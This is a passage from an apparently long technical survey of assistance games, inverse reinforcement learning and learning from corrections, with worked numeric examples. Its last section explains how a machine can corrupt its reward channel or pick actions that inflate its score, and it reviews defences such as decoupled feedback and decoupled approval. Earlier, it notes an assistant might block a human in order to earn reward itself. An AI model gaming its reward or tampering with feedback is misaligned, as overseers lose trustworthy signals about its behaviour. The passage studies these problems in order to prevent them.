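If the human knows how the machine will respond, one of each is best when 51 is greater than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ). This happens when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.446 and 0.554). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report the same range.

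With θ = 0.49, for example, two staples are worth 1.02 to the human and one of each item is worth 1. Making two staples, the plain demonstration, is therefore better by 0.02 immediately, but it leads the machine to make 90 staples worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the machine makes a batch worth 50.

The machine has no reason to change its responses once it knows the human is teaching. Two paperclips now mean θ is above 51/92, which makes a batch of paperclips an even better choice, and one of each still implies an average θ of ½. Neither player can do better by changing policy alone.

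Teaching helps only modestly in this game. Averaged over all values of θ, it raises the total from 69 to about 69.3, because only 11% of possible humans would change what they make. The general theorem shows only that games exist in which an expert demonstration is not the human's best response.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect in a larger experiment. They simulated humans who steered a robot around a grid for half of the available time. The robot then started from a random square and acted alone. The expert demonstration went straight to the square with the highest reward and stayed there. The teaching demonstration also visited other good areas, so the robot learned more about the places it might start from. Across 500 random reward functions, teaching demonstrations led to significantly lower regret than expert ones. Dividing the task into two phases also makes it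 possible to bound how much teaching a machine needs.

The robot also did better when it assumed that the human was somewhat noisy, since many reward functions predict the same near-perfect path.

### Pedagogic humans and pragmatic machines

A pedagogic human chooses actions to teach the machine the objective, while a literal human simply pursues it. A literal machine assumes that the human is literal. A pragmatic machine assumes that the human is teaching and interprets each action accordingly, as the pragmatic listener did with "some of the cookies".

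*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot that may use the pavement and has to infer from a person's route whether it may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human takes each route half the time, but a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. With equal priors, a literal machine that sees someone use the pavement assigns a probability of 1 / (1 + 0.5) = 2/3 to the grass being forbidden, while a pragmatic machine assigns a probability of 1.

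In the cooking game, the human can even teach by doing nothing. The robot starts with meat, which both dishes need. Malik and colleagues found that a literal human who wants soup may then start with any ingredient, and one who wants a sandwich may start with meat or bread. If the human picks bread, the robot still can't tell which dish they want. In the optimal solution, the human prepares tomatoes for soup and waits for a sandwich. Waiting would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but here the robot can infer from it that the human wants a sandwich. In their experiments, the optimal pair always prepared the right dish, while the literal pair failed up to half the time.

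### A faster way to compute the policies

Even for the small cooking example, the POMDP is awkward to solve. The coordinator has to consider every rule that assigns a human action to each θ, combined with every machine action. With four human actions, there are 4² = 16 rules for two dishes and 4⁶ = 4,096 for six.

Malik and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. Value iteration, the standard planning method, starts at the last step and works backwards. When it reaches an earlier step, the machine's plan already specifies how it will respond to each human action. For each dish, the algorithm can therefore work out directly which action is best for the human, without listing any rules. If the machine takes action aᴿ now, the value of its plan in state s when the human wants θ is

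V(s, θ) = R(s; θ) + γ × max over aᴴ of Σ T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) × V(s′, θ, plan after aᴴ)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The last term is the value of what the machine plans to do after seeing aᴴ, so the human accounts for what the action will teach the machine. This version of the Bellman update, the step that value iteration repeats, still finds an optimal policy. It reduces the time and memory for each step by a factor of |Aᴴ|^|Θ|, the number of rules.

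With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. With four or more recipes, the old method ran out of memory, but the new one handled up to six recipes in less than half a second. The problem is still hard because the machine must plan over every belief it might hold.

The same change allows for less rational humans. The algorithm can average over the human's actions, using a response model such as Boltzmann-rational choice, instead of taking the maximum. The human's choices must then depend on the true value of each action, which takes into account how the machine will react, and the machine must know the form of this dependence.

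Malik and colleagues also varied how the human behaved. When the simulated human taught as the game predicts, the pair prepared the right dish more than 90% of the time, even if the human's choices were noisy. When the human acted as if alone, the success rate fell to about 70%, or 40% with noise. The machine depends more on the human being willing to teach than on the human avoiding errors. A small pilot study suggested that people teach when they work with a robot, but the researchers call it very preliminary.

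### Acting before the objective is clear

*Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020) compares this approach with the more usual one, in which a machine first learns a reward function and then plans with it. In an assistance game, a single policy does both, so the machine can consider how its actions affect what it will learn and can start work before it knows the whole objective.

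Suppose a kettle takes four minutes to boil, and someone who wants tea or coffee is on the phone for the next five minutes. A machine that must learn which drink the person wants before it acts waits five minutes, asks, and then boils the water, so the drink is ready after nine minutes. A machine that solves the assistance game boils the water at once, since both drinks need it, and asks when the person is free. If there is only one clean cup, it leaves the cup empty until it knows which drink to make. It has no reason to ask about biscuits if there are none.

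If the machine can compute a good policy for the assistance game, these behaviours follow from maximising the shared reward, and a programmer does not have to add each one by hand.

Shah and colleagues also show that if the human's policy is fixed and known, the machine can find its best response by solving an ordinary single-agent POMDP. The human then doesn't have to follow a jointly computed policy, but the machine needs an accurate model of how the human responds. People are harder to model when they know that a machine is learning from them.

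### If the human is not teaching

Milli and Dragan ask which mistake is worse: interpreting a teaching human literally, or interpreting a literal human as a teacher. Write U(human, machine) for the shared payoff, with L for a literal player, T for a teaching human and P for a pragmatic machine. In every game with a shared payoff,

U(T, P) ≥ U(T, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

Each inequality follows from a definition. The first holds because the pragmatic machine is the best response to a teaching human. The second holds because a teaching human does at least as well with a literal machine as a literal human does. The third holds because the literal machine is the best response to a literal human. The human doesn't need to teach perfectly, only to do no worse with a literal machine than by acting literally.

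The pragmatic machine therefore has both the best and the worst outcome. In the grass example, a literal human who may walk on the grass uses the pavement half the time, and each time the pragmatic machine becomes certain, wrongly, that the human may not walk on the grass. The literal machine would sometimes be too uncertain, but later evidence could still correct it.

The ranking alone doesn't determine which machine to build, because the pragmatic machine is better if people do teach. So Milli and Dragan used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved around a grid with tiles of three colours, where each colour was either safe or carried a penalty. Some people played only for their own points, while others knew that another person would learn from their demonstration and received a bonus based on how well that person did.

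The literal machine inferred the costs at least as accurately as the pragmatic machine in both groups. Even with people trying to teach, the pragmatic machine did slightly worse, though the difference was not significant. Its model of teaching came from cognitive science, and the researchers used the parameters that best matched human demonstrations.

One reason is that people differ. The teaching model described only 70% of the teaching group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with this mixture, the pragmatic machine's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal machine's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since the pragmatic machine would still have been more accurate. People must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody has identified.

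As with the learned planners, a model that predicts people better does not always infer their objectives better. Suppose we record someone's gestures on nine mornings. On the three when they want tea, they nod twice and shrug once. On the six when they want coffee, they shrug twice and point four times. One model matches these frequencies exactly. A second matches them for tea but wrongly gives coffee a two-thirds chance of a shrug and a one-third chance of a point. The first model makes the recorded gestures four times as probable. Both models identify the drink from a nod or a point, so their inferences differ only after a shrug. With equal priors, the first then gives tea and coffee a probability of ½ each, while the second gives coffee ⅔. The second model infers the drinks better, because the person wanted coffee on two of the three mornings when they shrugged.

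This example, adapted from one in Milli and Dragan, depends on a second error. The machine's prior treats the drinks as equally likely, although coffee accounts for six of the nine mornings. With a correct prior, the accurate model is better at both tasks. But a real machine will usually have several errors, so its designer can't assume that fixing one improves the inference.

### A ceiling on literal inference

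Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal machine has a serious fault of its own. In their example, a human and a robot build one of two shapes, starting from two stacked blocks. The human places a third block, and then the robot places the last. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side. The second needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Each correctly placed block earns 1 point, and each misplaced one loses 1.

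Let b be the robot's prior probability that the human wants the first shape. A literal human who wants it must place a block at the side. One who wants the second shape places a block at the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the literal robot's belief in the first shape is therefore

b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the maximum, even if the robot assumes the human never makes a mistake. When b is below 1/3, the result is below ½, so the robot places its block on top and completes the second shape. If the human places a block on top instead, the first shape becomes impossible, so a human who wants the first shape cannot get it either way.

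If the human anticipates this robot and the robot chooses Boltzmann-rationally, the two objectives now lead to different first actions. A human who wants the second shape could start in either place, but starting on top removes all doubt about the shape, so the robot is more likely to finish correctly. With b = 0.2 and a rationality parameter of 1 for the robot, starting on top is worth 1.76 to this human and starting at the side is worth 1.32. A human who wants the first shape still starts at the side. A pragmatic robot that expects this can therefore tell the two objectives apart after one block.

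We can use the same game to check the ranking by Milli and Dragan. With b = 0.2 and a robot that no longer errs, the average rewards are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Teaching human | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The numbers match the ranking exactly. A literal human who wants the second shape places a block at the side half the time, and the pragmatic robot then builds the wrong shape.

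Lazarski and Fernández Fisac accept that pragmatic machines may be more sensitive to errors in the model, but argue that people have more control over these machines. A person who learns how the pragmatic robot responds can get either shape, while nothing they learn about the literal robot will help. This argument is good for machines that people use often enough to learn how they respond, but weaker for a machine that has to work correctly the first time a stranger uses it. The study also did not test whether people discover the convention.

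The remedy also covers only a limited class of games, called action-separable. In these games, no two objectives share a best teaching action, and after any of these actions the human and machine can still obtain as much reward as if the machine had known the objective from the start. One round of reasoning about each other then gives an optimal pair of policies, and computing it takes time proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|.

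A game with more objectives than human actions cannot meet the first condition. The paperclips game, for example, has infinitely many values of θ but only three actions, and teaching the robot can require the human to give up a little immediate reward. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave for future work games in which one action fits several objectives.

The theorem also describes a limit in which both players are perfectly rational. As the imagined robot makes fewer errors, the human has less reason to prefer one starting place over another. With b = 0.2 and a rationality parameter of 10, the advantage of starting on top falls from 0.44 to about 0.003, which a real person would hardly notice.

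### Building houses in Minecraft

Most of these games have only a few possible objectives. Earlier work had fewer than 20, but Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ in *AssistanceZero*. A human and an assistant build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions. The human can see a blueprint, but the assistant can't. Both gain 1 point for each block they correctly place or remove and lose 1 point for each error.

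The researchers fixed a model of the human and trained the assistant to respond to it, using the one-agent form of the problem. They compared eight human models. Two learned to maximise the reward, three imitated recordings of five people, and three combined imitation with planning. The table shows both reward maximisers and the best model from each of the other two groups.

| Human model | House built alone after 10 minutes | Error in predicting people's actions |
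|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 99% | 12.23 |
| Reward maximiser with planning | 100% | 6.85 |
| Imitation | 41% | 1.89 |
| Imitation with planning | 75% | 1.98 |
| Real people | 80% | – |

The reward maximisers built much faster than people and predicted their actions badly. Imitation predicted individual actions best, but its small errors accumulated and it fell behind. Laidlaw and colleagues chose imitation with planning for the main comparison because it was nearly as accurate, built at a human pace and produced assistants that also did well with the other models.

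They first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a simpler imitation model standing in for the human. Because the assistant didn't know the blueprint, it mostly misplaced blocks early in training, so it learned to build almost nothing. Even with several adjustments, it contributed only 7% of the house. One adjustment rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. The researchers warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might stop the human from building in order to do the work itself.

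Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the human will do next. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero uses these predictions to try out sequences of actions and pick a good one. With the same human model, the assistant built 27% of the house, and the human placed or removed 158 blocks, down from 200.

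The main comparison was with two methods that resemble the training of current AI assistants. In the first, an assistant predicted what a human builder would do next and acted when it was confident, like a code-completion program. In the second, the researchers trained this assistant further to imitate an expert human helper.

| Assistant | House completed | Blocks the human placed or removed | House built by the assistant |
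|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitates an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it once alone and once with each of three helpers, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 on average, the imitating assistant 1.7 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

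These results show that a machine can use an assistance game with a very large set of objectives, and that a response model fitted to a few people can carry over to others. They don't show that the method is better than reinforcement learning from human feedback. Laidlaw and colleagues left out that comparison, partly because it is hard to judge whether a step left was more helpful than a step up.

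The task also suits the theory unusually well because the blueprint states the objective completely, never changes, and is always available to the person. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training chatbots in a similar way. Written task descriptions would serve as the objectives, one language model would play the user, and another would judge whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask about unclear requests. But the designers would have to write descriptions that cover what real users want, and the judge could reward only what those descriptions contain.

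## Teaching in separate phases or only after errors

In an assistance game the human can teach at any moment, so each player has to anticipate the other, and the best results depend on a convention agreed in advance. Limiting when the human teaches removes much of this difficulty. In the simplest version, the human gives demonstrations and the machine then acts without further help. The machine can't influence the demonstrations, and the human doesn't have to react to the machine, so the machine only has to estimate some averages from a sample of demonstrations.

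### Matching feature totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a guarantee for this two-phase protocol. They assume the machine knows how the environment works, and that the reward in each state is a weighted sum of k known features, each between 0 and 1. In highway driving, the features might record the car's lane and its distance from the next car. Although Abbeel and Ng can drive, they doubt that they could write down the right weights.

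Let μ(π) list the total of each feature that a policy π collects on average, after discounting, and let w list the weights. The value of the policy is then

V(π) = w · μ(π)

which means multiplying each total by its weight and adding up the results. Suppose the machine finds a policy whose totals are within a distance ε of the human's. If the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1, the two policies differ in value by at most ε, whatever the weights are. The machine can therefore do about as well as the human without knowing what the human wants.

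Suppose Ana carries breakfast to the table, and only speed and steadiness matter. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total for each feature can be at most 10. Rushing gives totals of 9 for speed and 1 for steadiness, while creeping gives 1 and 9. Ana rushes on three mornings out of four and creeps on the fourth, so her average totals are 7 for speed and 3 for steadiness.

A robot that starts by creeping would learn from her as follows:

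1. It looks for the weights under which Ana beats every policy it has found so far by the largest margin. She has 6 more speed than creeping and 6 less steadiness, so it guesses that she likes speed and dislikes steadiness equally.
2. It computes the best policy for that guess, which is rushing, and adds it to the list.
3. It looks for new weights. None now gives Ana a margin, because her totals lie on the line between creeping and rushing, so it stops.
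4. It mixes the policies on its list to match her totals, choosing at random each morning to rush with probability ¾ and creep with probability ¼.

The guess in step 1 may be badly wrong, since Ana probably doesn't dislike steadiness, but the robot still serves her exactly as well as she serves herself. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* compares the procedure to a contest in which one program learns to distinguish the human's policy from every policy tried so far, and another looks for a policy that the first will misclassify as the human's.

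Abbeel and Ng prove that the search ends after a number of rounds of order k/((1−γ)²ε²), ignoring a logarithmic factor. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result is within ε of the human's value if the number of demonstrations is at least

2k / (ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

For Ana, with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 1,750 mornings. It is loose, but it depends on the number of features, not the number of states. In an experiment on a grid with 16,384 squares and 64 features, the machine came close to the expert's performance after a few demonstrations. A program that copied the expert's action in squares covered by the demonstrations and moved at random elsewhere needed far more demonstrations.

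The theorem doesn't require the human to be rational. It is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result because it guarantees only that the machine will do as well as the human, not as well as possible. The machine therefore never has to separate the human's goals from mistakes, and it copies both. In a driving simulator, one author demonstrated five styles for two minutes each, including one that hit as many other cars as possible, and the machine reproduced them all.

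### Doing better than the demonstrator

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, found a way to improve on a poor demonstrator. They assume that the designers know which features are good, so that no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. They then imagine an opponent who picks the weights to make the machine look as bad as possible beside the human. The machine chooses the mixture of policies ψ that does best against this opponent, which secures an advantage of

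v* = max over ψ of min over w of [w · μ(ψ) − w · μ(human)]

This is never negative, because for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the human.

Suppose the robot could also use a trolley, which Ana has never thought of. The trolley collects 6 of each feature. If Ana cared only about speed, always using the trolley would be worse than copying her. But if the robot rushes half the time and uses the trolley the other half, it collects 7.5 and 3.5, which is 0.5 more of each feature than Ana does.

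| Policy | Speed | Steadiness | Value if only speed matters | Value if both matter equally | Value if only steadiness matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 9 | 1 | 9 | 5 | 1 |
| Creep | 1 | 9 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Trolley | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Ana, or a robot that matches her totals | 7 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Half rush, half trolley | 7.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

With enough demonstrations, the machine's value is at least the human's plus v* − ε. With k features, the number of rounds of computation grows in proportion to log k instead of k log k.

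The extra 0.5 comes from knowing that speed and steadiness are both good, and the demonstrations alone could not have supplied it. Even without a demonstrator, the robot would use this knowledge to choose the trolley every time, which is worth 6 whatever the weights are. If the designers aren't sure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire advise including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature makes v* zero, so the machine goes back to matching the human.

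In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, a "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced this collision rate exactly. Syed and Schapire's machine drove at medium speed with no collisions, just as it did when it had no expert to watch. This is an improvement only because the designers were right that collisions are bad. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the sign of each feature is a normative assumption, and a machine that relies on it will overrule a human who wants the opposite.

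### What the machine gives up after the first phase

Once the machine starts acting, it can't ask about anything the demonstrations left open. The guarantee also holds only in the environment where Ana gave the demonstrations. Suppose the family moves to a house with two routes to the table. The first totals 6 for speed and 1 for steadiness, and the second totals 5 and 8. If Ana gives each feature a weight of one half, the routes are worth 3.5 and 6.5 to her. A robot that reused its guess from step 1, which treats steadiness as bad, would take the worse route. The robot also couldn't match her old totals of 7 and 3, because no mixture of these routes reaches 7 for speed.

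The machine may also lack a model of the environment. Syed and Schapire sketch a remedy in which the machine estimates the effects of actions the human takes often and assumes all others lead to a dead end. This is another form of pessimism, and it confines the machine to what the human has tried. The number of demonstrations the machine needs then grows with the cube of the number of states.

### Several like-minded teachers

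The first phase can have many demonstrators. Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, assume that each teacher acts optimally for their own weights, which equal a shared set of weights plus random noise. The machine is judged by the shared weights. If it matches the teachers' average feature totals, it does about as well as it would by imitating a randomly chosen teacher. The proof requires about 53,000 teachers for two features with γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05. Noothigattu and colleagues think such numbers are realistic for some uses, and mention an earlier system that drew on ethical judgements from 1.3 million people.

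A randomly chosen teacher may still be a poor guide. If the noise in each weight has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the average teacher's shortfall from the best policy is at most of order dσ, where d is the number of features, and more teachers won't reduce it. For example, suppose the shared weights are 1 for speed and 1 for steadiness, and there are three options:

| Option | Speed | Steadiness | Value under the shared weights | Teachers who choose it when σ = 1 |
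|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 1 | 1 | 2 | about 22% |
| Fast | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 | about 39% |
| Steady | −0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | about 39% |

Most teachers lean towards one feature or the other, so the best option is the least popular. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that in the worst case no method can do better than the average teacher, even with infinitely many teachers. They construct two sets of shared weights that make different options best. Under either set, a third of the teachers choose each option, so the data are the same.

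They also give an exception for problems with a single state, like this one. If the machine knows the distribution of the noise and the features vary enough, it can look for the shared weights that would produce the observed frequencies. In simulations with 500 teachers, this method reliably found the balanced option even when another option was more popular.

Pooling everyone's demonstrations may lose information. Kim and colleagues instead keep a separate constraint for each demonstrator. They show that two standard pooling methods can retain a fixed error about what an optimal person would want, even when the bound on their own method's error is arbitrarily small. However, their demonstrators all share one reward function, while the teachers in the model by Noothigattu and colleagues have different ones.

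### Teaching only after an error

The two-phase protocol has no remedy when the machine meets a new environment. Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the human come back, but only when the machine has done badly. The machine works for the same human on a series of tasks, and the reward in each task has two parts:

reward = θ + R

R is specific to the task and known to the machine, while θ belongs to the human, stays the same in every task and is unknown to the machine. For a self-driving car, R might reward parallel parking, while θ covers courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers, so a car using only R might park perfectly but block in the cars next to it.

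Behaviour in a single task always leaves infinitely many candidates for θ, but a series of tasks can identify θ up to a constant, because rewards in this model depend only on the state. How quickly they do so depends on who chooses the tasks.

Suppose the machine chooses which tasks the human demonstrates. To find out how much the human minds mud on the carpet, it could let them either stay in a muddy room for a known reward of 0.5 or leave for a neutral room worth 0. If the human stays, the mud's penalty is at most 0.5, and the machine can offer 0.25 next. If the human leaves, the machine can offer 0.75. Each demonstration halves the remaining range. If every state's reward lies between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations are enough to find the mud's reward to within 0.01.

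A demonstration here includes what the human does from every starting state, so one task can test all the states at once. The number of demonstrations needed is therefore of order log(1/ε), regardless of the number of states. The known task rewards also provide a scale, which optimal behaviour alone would not. But the machine must be able to change the environment and its rewards freely, which is rarely possible outside a simulator.

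Usually the environment determines which task comes next, and Amin and colleagues allow for the worst possible sequence of tasks for learning. The machine proposes a policy for each task. If that policy is worse than the best one by more than ε, the human demonstrates the best one. Otherwise the human does nothing.

### How each correction shrinks the possibilities

Let the two unknown numbers be Ana's weights for speed and steadiness, each between −1 and 1, and ignore the task rewards. Each pair of weights is a point on a plane. The machine keeps an ellipse containing every pair not yet ruled out, and plans using the point at its centre. Suppose that point is 0.6 for speed and 0.2 for steadiness, and the machine can either rush, with speed and steadiness features of 0.8 and 0.1, or creep, with features of 0.2 and 0.7. It calculates a value of 0.5 for rushing and 0.26 for creeping, so it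 rushes.

Ana corrects the machine by creeping. Creeping scores 0.6 lower on speed and 0.6 higher on steadiness than the machine's choice, so steadiness must matter more to her than speed. The machine's central estimate doesn't give steadiness more weight than speed, and neither does any estimate on one side of a straight line through it. The machine discards that half of the ellipse and draws the smallest ellipse that contains the other half.

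With d unknown weights, the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid, and each correction multiplies its volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))). For Ana, the area shrinks by at least 15% each time. It can't shrink forever, because an error larger than ε never rules out weights that are all within ε/2 of the true ones. The total number of such errors is therefore at most

2d(d+1) × log(4√d / ε)

or 48 for Ana with ε = 0.1, however many thousands of breakfasts the robot serves.

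| Tasks | Does the machine learn θ? | How many demonstrations it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The same task every time | No | One, which it can then copy |
| The machine chooses them | Yes, to within ε | Of order log(1/ε) |
| The world chooses them | Not necessarily | At most of order d² log(d/ε), one after each error |

The bottom row guarantees few errors, but not that the machine will ever know θ. If the tasks are all alike, the machine learns little about θ but has few errors left to make. It may still fail at an unfamiliar task after years without an error, and it learns something new from that failure.

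A person can't usually demonstrate a whole policy, so Amin and colleagues also consider single demonstrations. The human must start from the state where the machine went wrong, because an attempt from the beginning might never reach it. Demonstrations also vary by chance, so the machine collects a batch before it discards anything. The bound then grows roughly with d²/ε².

### Sharper bounds

Later work measures the total value lost instead of counting errors. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) reduced this problem to a game in which the machine repeatedly guesses a point and learns on which side of a line through that guess the true point lies. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) compares the machine to a junior doctor who recommends a treatment for each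 patient and then sees what the senior doctor chooses, but never learns the reasons or the size of any mistake. If the weights and the features of each option both have length at most 1, the paper's algorithm loses less than 13√d in total, however many patients there are.

With 100 features, the total loss is below 130, so at most 1,300 errors can each add more than 0.1 to the loss. Smaller errors may continue indefinitely. Sakaue (2026), in *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights*, reached the same growth rate a little earlier with a much slower algorithm. He notes that his bound doesn't limit the number of imperfect recommendations.

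No algorithm can improve on √d by more than a constant factor. If each of the first d patients raises a new consideration, the junior doctor can only guess, and will be wrong half the time.

### Incomplete features, missed errors and lasting damage

All these results require a list of features that covers what the human cares about. A small omission does limited harm in the two-phase protocol. Suppose breakfast noise changes Ana's reward by up to 0.2 per step in either direction, which adds up to at most 2 in total, and the robot has no feature for it. A robot that matches her other totals could still do up to 4 worse than her, because noise could add 2 to her total and subtract 2 from the robot's. The designers could avoid omissions by giving every combination of state and action its own feature, but the number of demonstrations needed grows with the number of features.

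The human must also demonstrate well, though Gupta and colleagues require less than Amin and colleagues do. Gupta and colleagues' bound still holds if the human's choice is at least as good as the machine's, provided we measure the loss against that choice. Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, allow some corrections to be worse than the machine's proposal in a restricted class of problems, such as picking a fixed number of items from a list. If C corrections are wrong, the total loss is at most of order (C + 1) × d log d, and the machine doesn't need to be given C in advance.

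The human has to notice an error before correcting it. Amin and colleagues suggest that a poor policy should not count as a mistake if the human does not realise it is poor. That is reasonable for a matter of taste, but not for a software installation that fails silently, as in the example by Lang and colleagues. The failure would not count as an error under the bound, and the machine would receive no correction, while the user's loss continued.

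The most serious assumption is that people can tolerate the errors. Amin and colleagues count every error above ε equally, whether the robot spills some tea or burns down the kitchen. Gupta and colleagues scale the problem so that the loss from any single choice is at most 2. In both protocols, the next task arrives whatever the machine did in the last one, so no error can make later value unattainable. A better learning algorithm wouldn't remove the danger, because Amin and colleagues also prove that any algorithm makes at least on the order of d log(1/ε) errors in the worst case. If even one of them could be irreversible, the human would have to step in before the machine acts.

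## When the machine can alter the evidence

In the protocols above, a correction from Ana means the same thing whatever the robot did before it. The results on demonstrations, comparisons and language similarly assume that the machine's own actions never corrupt the channel, though it may have too little data or misread it. A machine that acts in the same world as the people it learns from can break this assumption. It might damage a sensor by accident, or find that some action raises the score it receives without making anyone better off.

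### Corrupted rewards

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, model the problem by adding one function to a Markov decision process. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, which the machine never sees. What it sees is

observed reward(s) = Cₛ(true reward(s))

Here Cₛ is the corruption function, which converts the true reward in state s into the reward the machine observes. It leaves the reward unchanged in a sound state, but in a faulty one it might turn every reward into 1. Unlike ordinary noise, this error doesn't average out, because the machine observes a 1 each time it visits the faulty state. Regret is calculated using only the true reward.

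If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no policy does well in the worst case. Suppose the machine observes a reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the hall. These may be the true rewards, or both may be corrupted, so that the kitchen is worth 0 and the hall 1. The machine sees the same numbers in both worlds and so behaves the same way. Its true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1 for each step, and any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this pairing to prove that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. Armstrong and Mindermann's bound for people with unknown biases has the same form.

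Limiting the corruption is not enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues next assume that only a few states are corrupt, that the machine can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. They consider a Bayesian machine that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. If n states may be corrupt, and n is at least two, they can still construct a set of worlds in which the machine's average regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n. With ten such states, it approaches 0.9 out of a possible 1. After exploring, the machine settles in the state that looks best under its prior, but in one of the worlds that fit its observations, that state is the worst. The machine never detects the error because it gets evidence about a state only by being there.

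### Hearing about a state from elsewhere

The positive result changes this last feature by using decoupled feedback, which lets a machine in one state receive a report about the value of another. A faulty state may then distort every report the machine receives while in that state, but not the reports it receives elsewhere.

Suppose a robot moves between a hall, a kitchen and a study, and knows that at most one room is corrupt. In fact the kitchen is worth 1, the other two rooms are worth 0, and the study is corrupt.

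| Where the robot is | Report on the hall | Report on the kitchen | Report on the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Study | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Majority | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without decoupling, the robot would learn about each room only from inside it, and would see 0, 1 and 1. One of these numbers might be wrong, so four reward functions are possible, and the robot can't tell whether the kitchen or the study is the better room. With all nine reports, it can take a majority vote on each room, which is always right because at most one report in each column can be false.

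Everitt and colleagues prove the general version. Suppose at most q states are corrupt and, for every state, the machine can get a report either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. Then it learns the true reward function in a finite expected time, and its average regret shrinks to zero. The bound on that time is loose. If the robot can move directly between any two rooms, the bound is 972 steps for collecting the nine reports. The proof also requires that the machine can always get from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover environments with traps.

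This gives a reason to prefer some channels to others. An ordinary reward signal describes only the present state. Stories can describe almost any state from anywhere, as can careful human evaluations of situations the machine is not in. A person's choices in an assistance game fall in between, because they compare the states the person could reach from the present one. Everitt and colleagues therefore judge stories and careful evaluations the safest.

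The vote works only against errors that depend on where the machine is. If the human holds the same mistaken view in every room, all the reports agree and the majority is wrong. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational or biased evaluators need different assumptions. They also offer a partial remedy for machines without decoupled feedback, which is to choose at random among the states that look good instead of always going to the one that looks best. If 100 states look good and 5 of them are corrupt, such a machine ends up in a corrupt state only 5% of the time. (The delegation results in the next section rely instead on an advisor who can avoid corruption.)

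### Asking about one action while taking another

Majority votes need a list of states that the machine can revisit. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to single actions, in a form that fits standard learning algorithms. At each step the machine chooses an action to take and, independently, an action to ask about. The human scores how much they approve of the second action, and the machine learns only from that score.

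Suppose the machine currently takes each of two actions half the time. One is useful and has an approval of 1. The other has an approval of 0 but adds 10 to the next score.

| Action | True approval | Average score if the machine asks about the action it takes | Average score if it chooses the question independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Corrupting | 0 | 10 | 5 |

In the third column, the corrupting action gets the whole bonus, so an ordinary learner comes to prefer it. In the last column, the bonus is present half the time no matter which action the question is about, so it adds 5 to both scores and the useful action stays ahead by 1.

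Uesato and colleagues prove this for corruption that adds an amount that depends only on the state, not on the question. One of their algorithms changes its policy, on average, exactly as it would without corruption. For the other, differences between estimates converge to the true differences in approval. Neither algorithm requires the human to recognise corruption.

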